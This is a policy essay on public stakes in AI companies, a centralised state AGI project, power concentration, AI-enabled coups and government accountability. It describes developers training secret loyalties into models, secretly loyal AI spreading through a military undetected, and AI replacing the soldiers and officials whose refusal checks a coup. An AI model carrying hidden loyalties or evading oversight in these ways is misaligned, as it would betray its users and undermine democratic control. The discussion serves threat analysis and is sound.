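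DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies that human knowledge is also a public resource, and far more valuable than oil. A state AGI programme could avoid this dispute by asking for shares in return for its money, as the US government did with Intel. A company that disliked the terms could refuse the money.

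One advantage of an AI fund over a diversified fund like Norway's is that its shares would probably rise most if AI replaced many workers, which is when people would need the money. But this is true only if AI companies keep the profits from automation. If competition forced their prices down, the gains would go to the businesses that use AI, and the fund could lose value while people were losing their jobs.

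### When the shareholder is also the regulator

DeHaven also argues that the government cannot stay neutral towards a company it partly owns, because it buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute AI companies. Events in summer 2026 show how such a conflict could arise. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of its GPT-5.6 models, and Commerce Department export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. News of OpenAI's 5% offer appeared a few days later. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed the stake with Lutnick and Bessent, who were also involved in the talks about releasing GPT-5.6. There is no evidence that the offer affected the government's decisions. But if the government had already owned the shares, it would have profited from releasing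 OpenAI's models early and from keeping Anthropic's off the market.

The federal government collects about $5 trillion a year in revenue. An extra $2.1 billion under OpenAI's plan would give it little reason to relax a safety rule, although officials might still want to protect a company in which every voter had a share. The $350 billion from a Sanders fund would equal about 7% of federal revenue, enough to raise the concern, familiar from oil states, that a government with its own income depends less on its citizens.

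If the government held a stake in every leading company, that would remove its reason to favour one of them. But it would also have less reason to want them to compete, because an owner of several competitors gains little when one takes customers from another. American law bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, but the American Action Forum's *AI* points out that the government could put a different person on each board and still direct the whole industry.

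The Sanders bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competitors. This rule could prevent the commission from slowing AI down when it threatens the public, which is what Sanders most wants. If the commission delayed a dangerous model at one company, customers could move to another, but if it delayed similar models at every company, a court might find that it had coordinated competitors. A regulator could impose the same delay on the whole industry without owning any shares.

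Non-voting shares would stop the government from directing managers, but it would still profit when the companies did. An independent fund with small holdings, like Norway's, would reduce this conflict of interest further. A tax on all companies would give officials less reason to prefer OpenAI's profits to another company's, but some conflict would remain because the government already collects more when AI companies earn more.

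### Investment and losses

The Sanders bill would discourage companies from raising money by selling shares. A company worth $100 billion after paying the initial tax would belong half to the public and half to private owners. If it sold new shares for $10 billion to build a data centre worth that much, it would have to give the Treasury the same number of shares for nothing. The company would then be worth $110 billion, of which the public would own $55 billion, the new investors $10 billion and the original private owners $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. The original private owners would gain only if the data centre were worth more than twice what it cost.

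If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, its owners would gain from any data centre worth more than it cost. The bill would therefore push AI companies to borrow, which would make them more likely to fail in a crash. Congress could avoid this by taxing only the shares that exist at the start, but the public's stake would then shrink each time a company issued new ones.

A single 5% gift would have a much smaller effect on investment, and might even encourage it. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a government stake could ease investors' worries about regulation before OpenAI sells shares to the public. But he also expects other countries to demand similar stakes before they let American AI companies into their markets. If ten governments each got 5%, together they would own half the company.

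Sanders denies that the public could lose money on the stock. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he said. The Treasury would pay nothing, but existing shareholders, including pension funds and ordinary savers, would lose $7 trillion on the first day. Eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up over 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so almost anyone with a retirement account would lose something. Many people would still gain overall. The richest 1% own nearly a third of American wealth and the poorer half only 2.5%, according to Mallaby, so an equal payment to everyone would be worth more to most poor households than the shares they lost.

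Taxpayers could also face losses later. The fund is not allowed to rescue failing AI companies, but Congress could rescue them with other money, and would find it hard to refuse if households relied on the dividend. In internal documents, OpenAI projects losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants a government stake because it would persuade investors that the government will keep OpenAI in business. If he is right, taxpayers would be giving the company a valuable guarantee in return for about $6 each a year, and a single rescue could cost more than decades of those payments.

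### Does public ownership make AI more democratic?

David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, warns that nationalising AI would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. He fears a central government AI that could rewrite history, watch Americans and withhold benefits from people whose behaviour officials disliked. Only some forms of public ownership would give the state that kind of control. The Sanders commission could block a company's decisions and fill half its board, while a shareholder with 5% can do neither. The government can also control AI companies without owning shares, so refusing public stakes would not remove that power. In summer 2026 it held up models from both OpenAI and Anthropic without owning any part of either.

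Wilkins and Tucker think public ownership could strengthen democracy, because shares could give the public a say in how a handful of companies are changing work and public debate. They note that governments own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, and argue that this has limited the movement of jobs abroad. They also criticise the Trump administration for acquiring its stakes with little or no public debate. The Intel deal supports that criticism, since Congress never voted on the stake and the public had no say when Lutnick asked other companies to consider buying Intel's chips.

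Public shares give citizens a voice only if the people who vote those shares answer to the citizens. The Sanders commission would publish its votes every quarter and report each year on what its directors had done. But commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A party that held the presidency and both chambers of Congress could draw up every list of candidates and choose every nominee, although no more than four of the seven commissioners could be members of that party.

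## Would a state programme concentrate power more than private companies do?

The commission in the Sanders bill could block AI companies' decisions, but the companies would still build and hold the models. A centralised project would give the government the best models in the country, and nobody else there would have comparable ones. That would almost certainly concentrate power more than today's industry does. It is harder to say whether it would be more dangerous, because the alternative is to leave power with a handful of unelected company leaders whom few people can overrule.

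### One project against several

Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues compare a single merged project with several companies in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. The paper describes three ways merging the West's leading developers would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitors, people outside it would have less access to advanced AI, and it would work more closely with the US government than several companies could.

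Competitors can expose one another's wrongdoing. Suppose a developer secretly trained its model to put the developer's interests ahead of the user's, which researchers call a secret loyalty. Detecting it would take experts with similar models of their own, and if the companies merged into a single state project, almost all of those experts would work for that project.

Even one competitor would help a great deal. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson suggests that two developers who train their models separately could check each other's models for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's AI operate a robot and give the other company's AI the power to shut it down. If one competitor has a 50% chance of finding a secret loyalty, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one finds it to 75%, and adding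 a third raises it to 88%. On these numbers, going from four developers to two would do less harm than going from two to one.

The companies have not been merged, so the past two years provide no evidence of what losing competitors would do. Competition did not prevent every abuse in that period. Davidson says, for example, that Elon Musk altered the instructions given to the chatbot Grok so that it would promote political views Musk likes. People who objected could at least switch to another chatbot. Staff can also expose problems. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports poor security at leading developers, based on accounts from the developers' own staff. Staff on a government project could do the same, but they would risk prosecution if the work were classified.

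Second, a single state project could restrict access to the best models. Competing companies sell theirs because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. Without competitors, the project would lack that incentive, so officials could keep the most capable model for themselves and release a weaker one, or none. This privileged access would leave journalists, opposition parties and courts with worse tools than the government they are supposed to watch.

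In summer 2026, the US government delayed the release of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though both were private companies. That weakens this part of Forethought's case, because having several developers does not guarantee access if one government can stop them all. But the public knew which models were delayed, and the companies had a commercial reason to press for their release, whereas a centralised project could finish a better model and keep it secret.

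Foreign developers also limit how exclusive a Western project could be. Harris and Harris note that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's most advanced public model on many tests. A Western monopoly would give its owners privileged access only while they stayed well ahead of China. If they kept that lead, other countries would have reason to worry. Davidson points out that American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, whereas a ruler who controlled all of them could charge foreigners whatever he liked.

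Forethought's third effect is that a centralised project and the state would become less independent of each other. Senior officials have limited attention, so a president can work more closely with one project than with five, and the project would gain access to the state's other resources. When Anthropic clashed with the Department of War early in 2026, it could object to some military uses of its AI because it was a separate company with its own terms. A centralised project would not have that separation, so the same disagreement would be between an official and his superior.

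The government and the AI companies have grown closer even without a centralised project. OpenAI, for example, held talks with the government about a public stake in the company while also discussing the release of its models. A centralised project should therefore be compared with an industry that already depends on the government's goodwill, so the difference in how much power each would concentrate is smaller than it looked when Forethought published its paper in December 2024.

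The same three effects are weaker under most other forms of state involvement.

| Form | Competing developers | Outsiders' access to the best AI | Ties to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute and research grants | Perhaps a few more | Slightly wider | Little change |
| Procurement | No change, unless one supplier wins most of the work | No change, unless the government buys exclusive use | Closer |
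| Public stake | No change | No change | Closer, especially if the state appoints directors |
| Public-private partnership | Fewer, if the partners pool their chips | Depends on the agreement | Much closer |
| Centralised project | One | Whatever the government allows | The government runs the developer |

A centralised project could try to reproduce the benefits of competition, for instance by letting many companies adapt and resell its models. Forethought objects that a later government could cancel this policy. Competing companies, by contrast, have to sell their models to survive.

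### Racing and security

Concentrated power might be acceptable if a single project made AI safer. Forethought finds that a single project could either reduce or increase the pressure to race, and could make models either harder or easier to steal.

A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another, but regulation might reduce that racing without one. Competition also has some safety benefits, since a company that wants to look responsible may publish safety research or examine a competitor's system for faults.

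A merged project's effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling the companies' chips would lengthen the American lead, giving the US more room to slow down when its AI becomes dangerous. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China could respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to pause, even with a long lead.

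China has already stepped up its AI efforts without an American national project to provoke it. In January 2025, within days of the announcement of Stargate, a private American data-centre venture, China announced a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure. That is about $137 billion at market exchange rates, although Harris and Harris put it at $275 billion because a yuan buys more in China. The investment may not have been a response to Stargate, since a plan that large probably took more than a few days to prepare. DeepSeek also reportedly made some employees hand in their passports.

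Harris and Harris doubt that China could try much harder than it already does. If they are right, an American merger would provoke a weaker reaction than Forethought fears. But China has so far built an industry of competing companies, which it could still merge. Harris and Harris themselves expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt an American project as soon as it learned of one. They also say the project's electricity use would make it impossible to hide.

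Merging the companies' work into one project would also have mixed effects on security. One project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them and better help from the intelligence agencies. But it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew very large it would have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Whether security improves overall depends on the attacker. A criminal group might give up when the defences improved, while China might try harder. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep dangerous AI from weaker groups than to stop China from stealing it.

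Its authors conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is "probably net bad", because the concentration of power seems a large and likely harm while the benefits are doubtful. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

That best guess depends on judgements that other people may not share, including that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher, and expects a single project to be more careful, could reasonably prefer to centralise. So could someone who doubts that the government can secure several companies at once or regulate the race between them. Events in 2025 and 2026 did not settle these questions.

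Forethought disputes the claim, made by some supporters of a single project, that there is no real choice because the industry will end up with one developer anyway. If AI earns $300 billion a year and a competitive project costs $100 billion a year, three equal projects can cover their costs. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but only one will remain if revenue doesn't grow with costs, or if one developer gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

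### The case for putting the state in charge

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that private development would also concentrate power, because only two or three developers will be able to afford the most capable models. He thinks the head of one of them could become powerful enough to overthrow the US government, and that the company's employees could not prevent a coup by refusing to help, because AI would be doing most of their work. Critics of a state project, by contrast, often compare it with an industry in which power is widely spread.

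The companies' internal checks are weak. Aschenbrenner writes that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". The best-known case is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the new board's job was "to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. Another AI researcher, citing OpenAI as an example, thought a single executive might eventually be the only person with access to a company's most advanced work.

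Governments have older and better-tested checks on their power than companies do. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Courts can overrule officials, legislatures can refuse them money, and generals can disobey illegal orders. Aschenbrenner points out that the American armed forces could already seize power if they chose to. The country guards against this with one chain of command under civilian control, not by letting several private companies keep their own nuclear arsenals. He would treat superintelligence, his term for AI much smarter than people, the same way.

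This is a good answer to the claim that having more owners is always safer, but the government's checks work only on things it has to disclose. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests requiring the Senate to confirm the leaders of an AI project.

Security is the other main argument for the state. Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and researchers at the leading developers. They conclude that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all of those developers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. These sources are anonymous. The public cases Harris and Harris cite are less dramatic, and include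 a former Google engineer who took trade secrets and hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees.

They also found that an attack costing $20,000 could put a data centre worth billions of dollars out of action for six months, and that the owners could prevent it for a few hundred thousand dollars. Teams that studied existing data centres reached the preliminary conclusion that these could not be made secure against the most capable states. If so, developers need new sites designed to be secure from the start. Some of the necessary standards are classified.

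None of this requires a merger, because the state could build secure sites for several developers or make them build their own. Harris and Harris want strong protection for the existing companies whether or not there is a national project. Their best argument for a single site is that links between distant data centres are too easy to attack, and that is a reason for each developer to keep its own chips together.

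Harris and Harris are also wary of the state, and report that most of the specialists they asked, including some government officials, thought the government would manage such a project badly day to day. They favour a public-private partnership in which companies develop the AI while officials supervise them and monitor security. They warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and that secrecy would keep the group in charge small. Forethought shares these worries, although Harris and Harris start from the opposite concern.

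They think the worst outcome would be for China to build superintelligence first, because Xi Jinping would then control it with no checks. This concern supports an American project only if the project would make an American lead more likely, and Forethought doubts that it would.

The US government's interventions in summer 2026 offer some support to both sides. They restrained company leaders without nationalising their companies, but executive branch officials made the decisions, so the interventions are weak evidence that courts and legislatures would control a state project.

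### When rulers no longer need people to obey

Aschenbrenner trusts the chain of command partly because generals may refuse an illegal order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove that protection. Seizing power illegally has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out decisions and engineers who keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn others. If AI does their jobs, the ruler no longer needs their cooperation.

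This protection depends heavily on how many people a plot needs. Suppose each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number to ten, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a plot that needs fewer people is still much easier to keep secret.

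The report describes three dangers. Leaders could openly replace people with AI that obeys them personally and ignores the law. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI that other people use. A small group could gain privileged access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The first danger comes mainly from heads of state and the second from company leaders, while either could exploit privileged access.

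A head of state already controls the army, the police and the intelligence services. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI can look like ordinary modernisation, so the early steps do not have to be secret. A president would still need the AI itself, and developers could refuse to supply it without safeguards, though Davidson told AXRP that a few companies might be in a weak position if a president insisted. He thinks the danger is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have already concentrated much of the power in their own hands.

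A company leader would start with control of the AI but no army. To take over a country, the leader would need AI systems secretly loyal to them to spread through the military undetected. Armed forces already look for foreign sabotage and would have their own reviewers, and Davidson thinks the technical difficulty alone might defeat the plan. The leader would also have to be sure that the AI was loyal. But few people inside a company could stop its chief executive from trying.

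Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He imagines two steps that each have a 40% chance, which would give 16%, and then wonders whether to add the risk from a president to the risk from a company. The estimate is too rough to show whether a president or a company is more likely to carry out a coup.

A centralised project would reduce the danger from company leaders, because no independent company would have the best AI. But it would increase the danger from a president, who would gain access to that AI. Whoever ran the project day to day might be a new source of danger, because they would have the same control over the model as a company's chief executive and much closer contact with the armed forces.

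Davidson thinks a centralised project designed to prevent coups could improve on the current situation, in which very little constrains the companies and nothing explicitly stops a president from demanding AI without safeguards. He thinks several regulated developers would be safer still. Most proposals, however, are for projects designed mainly for speed and secrecy, which would have few of the constraints that his more hopeful version depends on.

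### A government that no longer needs taxpayers

Citizens can lose power without anyone plotting a coup, because a government that gets most of its money from AI may have less reason to listen to them. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, argues that states build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If machines do the work, this spending no longer pays for itself, and citizens can no longer bargain by threatening to withhold their labour or taxes.

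*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. States depend on people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which keeps governments responsive even between elections. As AI takes over each role, voting may continue but have less influence. This could happen without a coup, through many small decisions that each seem sensible, such as using AI to answer letters to a ministry or to patrol a border.

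Korinek and Lockwood note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries raise most of their tax revenue from people's earnings. If AI replaced workers, that revenue could shrink just as more people needed help. A government would then have to raise money elsewhere, most obviously from the companies or the public project that owned the AI.

Critics question whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the most convincing versions depend either on AI that does not do what people want or on some people gaining power over others. In the second case, the fiscal argument explains how a small group might come to need everyone else less, but the group would still have to choose to neglect them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted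 progress in AI. A long pause would give voters and legislatures time to respond.

Elections also give governments a reason to care about people, apart from the taxes they pay. Pensioners in rich democracies pay relatively little tax on earnings, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. People without jobs could use their votes in the same way as long as elections are fair. The fiscal argument is therefore most worrying when combined with the danger of a coup, since a ruler who could ignore elections would have neither taxes nor votes as a reason to spend money on the public.

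### What oil did to democracy

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments have long had a large income that does not come from taxing workers. Political scientists call them rentier states, after the rents, or unearned income, that fund them. The term "resource curse" refers to the harms that such income is supposed to cause, including slow growth, corruption and dictatorship.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) reported the first large statistical test of the political part of the curse. Countries usually become more democratic as they grow richer, and Ross wanted to know whether oil wealth was an exception. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that those that exported more oil tended to be more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of crops and other commodities did not.

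Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. All three have a possible equivalent in AI:

- **Rentier effect.** The government keeps taxes low and gives out favours, so people demand less of it. Dividends from a national AI fund could work in the same way, particularly if politicians set the amount each year.
- **Repression effect.** Oil money pays for stronger security forces. AI might make surveillance cheaper as well as helping to pay for it.
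- **Modernisation effect.** Growth based on oil does not bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy. This matters less in a country like the United States, where those changes happened long ago.

However, comparing countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia has a lot of oil and no democracy, but it might have been an absolute monarchy without the oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following the same countries over long periods to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such decline, and many of their tests suggested that the countries became slightly more democratic.

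O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also followed countries over time. They found no robust long-run effect of oil income on the usual index of democracy or on measures of civil liberties and political rights. Outcomes vary widely between countries. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite being major oil producers.

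Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo's own data do show oil harming democracy, but only from the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies owned most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments nationalised the industry in that decade and began to receive the money themselves. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little harm to democracy until the state controlled the income from it. This claim is the part of the oil research most relevant to who should own AI, but the evidence for it is still disputed.

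Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, draws a narrower conclusion than he did in 2001: he finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. This fits many of the exceptions, because oil money can help a dictator stay in office without turning a democracy into a dictatorship. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which The Intelligence Curse cites, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

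Norway belongs to the second group. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, adds that it had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government closely. Its strict limits on spending from its oil fund came later and resulted partly from those institutions. A country that copied the fund without the institutions could not expect the same result.

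Dictators with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think that rulers such as Oman's share the money when they face a serious threat of revolt. AI that watched everyone and fought for the government would reduce that threat, so autocrats with AI might behave more like the rulers of Equatorial Guinea.

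The oil evidence is thus fairly reassuring for established democracies and much less so for autocracies. But it probably understates the danger from AI, because no oil state has been able to do without its people altogether. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and it has a reason to educate them for other work because it expects the oil to run out. A state with AGI might not need the staff or expect its income to run out.

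### Taxing private companies could have the same effect

The fiscal argument applies to private AI as well as to a state programme. The Intelligence Curse expects government revenue from AI to come mainly from taxes on private companies. In 2022, taxes on company profits provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The Intelligence Curse suggests treating a rise in AI's share of revenue towards these oil shares as a warning sign.

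AI's share of government revenue depends on the tax rate as well as on who owns the AI. Suppose AI makes profits of $10 trillion a year in the United States, where the federal government now collects about $5 trillion a year in total. The table shows what share of federal revenue would come from AI if other revenue stayed the same, and if it halved because people earned less.

| How the government gets its share | Other revenue stays at $5 trillion | Other revenue falls to $2.5 trillion |
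|---|---|---|
| 21% tax on private AI profits | 30% | 46% |
| 80% tax on private AI profits | 62% | 76% |
| Full public ownership | 67% | 80% |

At today's tax rate, the government would depend on AI for revenue about as much as Norway's depends on oil, or somewhat more if wages fell. Full state ownership would bring that dependence close to Saudi Arabia's level. A very high tax on private companies would do the same, and a government might need one to support people who had lost their jobs. A low tax would keep the state less dependent on AI but leave most of the profit with the companies' owners, who could use it to buy political influence.

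Ownership affects whom the government has to please. If three or four private companies provided half its revenue, their leaders could threaten to move abroad or cut investment, and officials would listen to them more than to ordinary voters. A government that owned its AI would not face that threat. But private owners can also sometimes check a government, and under state ownership nobody outside the state could withhold that revenue from a president who ignored a court or cancelled an election.

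## Could legislatures, courts and auditors hold a programme to account?

If the state owned the country's leading AI, private owners could no longer restrain the government by refusing it money or cooperation. Citizens would have to rely on legislatures, courts, auditors and the press. The political scientist Mark Bovens calls officials accountable when they must explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A newspaper usually provides only information about what officials did, whereas a court can also question, judge and penalise them, but only if somebody brings a case.

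### The instruments and how secrecy weakens them

The US Congress's strongest instrument is its control of spending, because the constitution forbids the executive to spend money that Congress has not appropriated by law. Congress used this power over the Genesis Mission in 2026, when both chambers refused the $1.2 billion that the White House had requested. The power is harder to use on secret programmes, because their budgets sit in a classified annex that members can read only in a secure room, and many vote on it without reading it. It is also little help against actions that cost the government almost nothing, such as asking a company to delay a model.

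Committees can summon officials to testify under oath, but the majority party decides which hearings to hold and seldom wants to embarrass a president of its own party. If the subject is classified, the committee meets in private and members cannot repeat what they heard, so voters cannot judge the answers. Companies can also withhold information by claiming it is a trade secret, and a committee that has never seen the model will struggle to tell whether the claim is reasonable.

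Auditors read the contracts and accounts that politicians have no time for, as British auditors have done with publicly funded research infrastructure. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and each large department has an inspector general. To audit an AGI project, they would need staff with security clearances who could judge whether a training run was worth its price, and contracts that gave them access to the suppliers' accounts. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal by the president. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Energy Department's. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

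Courts can overturn a decision only if someone harmed by it sues, and people harmed by a secret programme may not know they have been. The government can also withhold evidence by claiming that it contains state secrets. The US Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash asked for the accident report. The report, which the air force declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment on board.

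The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts classified documents and companies' confidential business information. The second exemption matters more for a programme that works through contractors. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, the government can generally withhold business information that a company normally keeps private and supplied in confidence, without having to show that publication would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Act does not cover a company's own files.

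When official channels fail, the public depends on staff who speak out. The main federal whistleblower law does not cover the intelligence agencies, whose employees must take complaints to an inspector general or to Congress's intelligence committees. Anyone who gives classified documents to a reporter risks prison, and judges have not let defendants argue that publication served the public. Employees of AI companies face confidentiality agreements, although a 2025 California law protects some who report serious safety risks. Newspapers are much harder to silence. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop them from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but they had the papers only because an analyst had copied them.

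### The Manhattan Project and the 1946 settlement

The Manhattan Project escaped almost all of these checks. It had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, and for its first two years Congress paid for it without knowing. The army took the money from general headings in its budget, such as "Expediting Production". By February 1944 the sums were too large to hide this way, so War Secretary Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House. Four senators learned of the project in June. These leaders agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to other members. Before the bombing of Hiroshima, officials seem to have briefed only about a dozen of the 531 members of Congress.

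Harry Truman nearly uncovered the Manhattan Project while he was a senator. His committee investigated waste in war contracts, and in 1943 it began asking about a huge plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the inquiry, and Truman agreed. He received a full briefing only in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. Earlier that year, Representative Albert Engel had threatened to question the spending in open debate in the House. The War Department persuaded him to keep quiet and took him and four colleagues to see the uranium plants in Tennessee. The government had also asked editors in 1943 not to mention atomic research, and nearly all complied.

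Supporters of a secret AGI project could point out that Congress would probably have approved the money for the Manhattan Project anyway, and that open debate would probably have alerted Germany. But the secrecy hid the bomb from Congress better than from foreign spies, since Soviet intelligence knew far more about it than did most of the politicians who were paying for it.

Congress took control of the atomic programme after the Second World War. The War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic energy, but many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act instead, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Five months later the army handed its laboratories and factories to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members needed the Senate's approval. The Act also created a Joint Committee on Atomic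 Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". This meant the commission had to volunteer information, whereas most agencies can wait for a committee to ask for it.

The Act preserved secrecy by making information about bomb design and the production of bomb material secret from the moment anyone created it, even if no official had classified it. The joint committee learned a great deal but could tell the public little, and it became an advocate for the work it was supposed to oversee. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and later members promoted nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

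The timing is the most worrying part of this history for AGI. Congress passed the law establishing civilian control a year after the government had built the bomb and used it twice. On the same schedule, Congress would legislate only after a small group had AGI, and by then the group might be able to ignore the law.

### Scrutiny of the Genesis Mission

Gibbons recalls that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but Wright's department runs the Genesis Mission far more openly than the army ran the original Manhattan Project. Anyone can read the mission's budget request and list of grant winners, and Congress has argued about its funding in public.

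Hearings have provided less scrutiny. The House Science Committee held one on 10 December 2025, about two weeks after the Genesis Mission began. House Science Committee's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists a single witness, Darío Gil, who directs the mission. Members asked him about data privacy and the choice of partners, according to MeriTalk, and Democrats worried about energy costs. But no independent expert or auditor was there to contradict his answers. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, complained in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement at Hearing on Genesis Mission* that the committee had not heard from any agency head or inspector general in that Congress. Energy Secretary Chris Wright first appeared before it in June 2026, more than 16 months after taking office, AIP reports.

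There appears to be no published audit of the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy awarded the first grants only in July 2026, so it is too early to audit results, but auditors could already examine how it chose the winners. The executive order that launched the mission requires the energy secretary to report on its progress to the president every year, but does not require a report to Congress.

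The legal form of the mission's agreements also affects what outsiders can check. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations in December 2025, including Anthropic, AMD and Amazon Web Services. In the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called them "research partnerships". A memorandum of understanding usually records what each side hopes to do without committing anyone to pay for anything, so an auditor would find few commitments to check. The department lists the members of a later consortium as the 17 national laboratories, five nuclear-weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies and other organisations. That mixture could make it hard for outsiders to tell which work is open science and which is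 classified.

The grants are more binding. The department offers "other transaction" agreements for them, which are flexible contracts that avoid most of the standard rules for federal purchases and grants. Its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* include one version that reimburses costs and another that pays when the recipient reaches a milestone. Milestones make accountability easier because the department can stop paying when a team misses one.

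The sample agreements also offer a choice between "open" and "proprietary" data rights, so taxpayers may fund some data that they cannot see. At Fermilab, a national laboratory, a clause in the *FFDG Prime Contract* lets agreements with companies under the law on cooperative research help determine who has rights to the data. That law allows a laboratory to withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years, even from freedom-of-information requests. This protection may attract more companies, but in AI a result can become obsolete within five years, before anyone outside the project can test it.

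Congress may soon ask more questions. After the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, the law firm WilmerHale told AI companies to prepare for congressional inquiries early in 2027 (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

### How the government held back models it did not own

Within two weeks in June 2026, the US government restricted the release of models from two private companies. It issued an order against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI, and the two methods had very different consequences for accountability.

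| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | From 12 June until about 30 June, with a partial exemption on 26 June | From 26 June until 9 July |
| Legal basis | Export-control law | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Who acted | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order | Two White House offices made the request |
| Official criteria | None published | None published |
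| Possible review | A lawsuit, which ended before any ruling | No order for a court to review |

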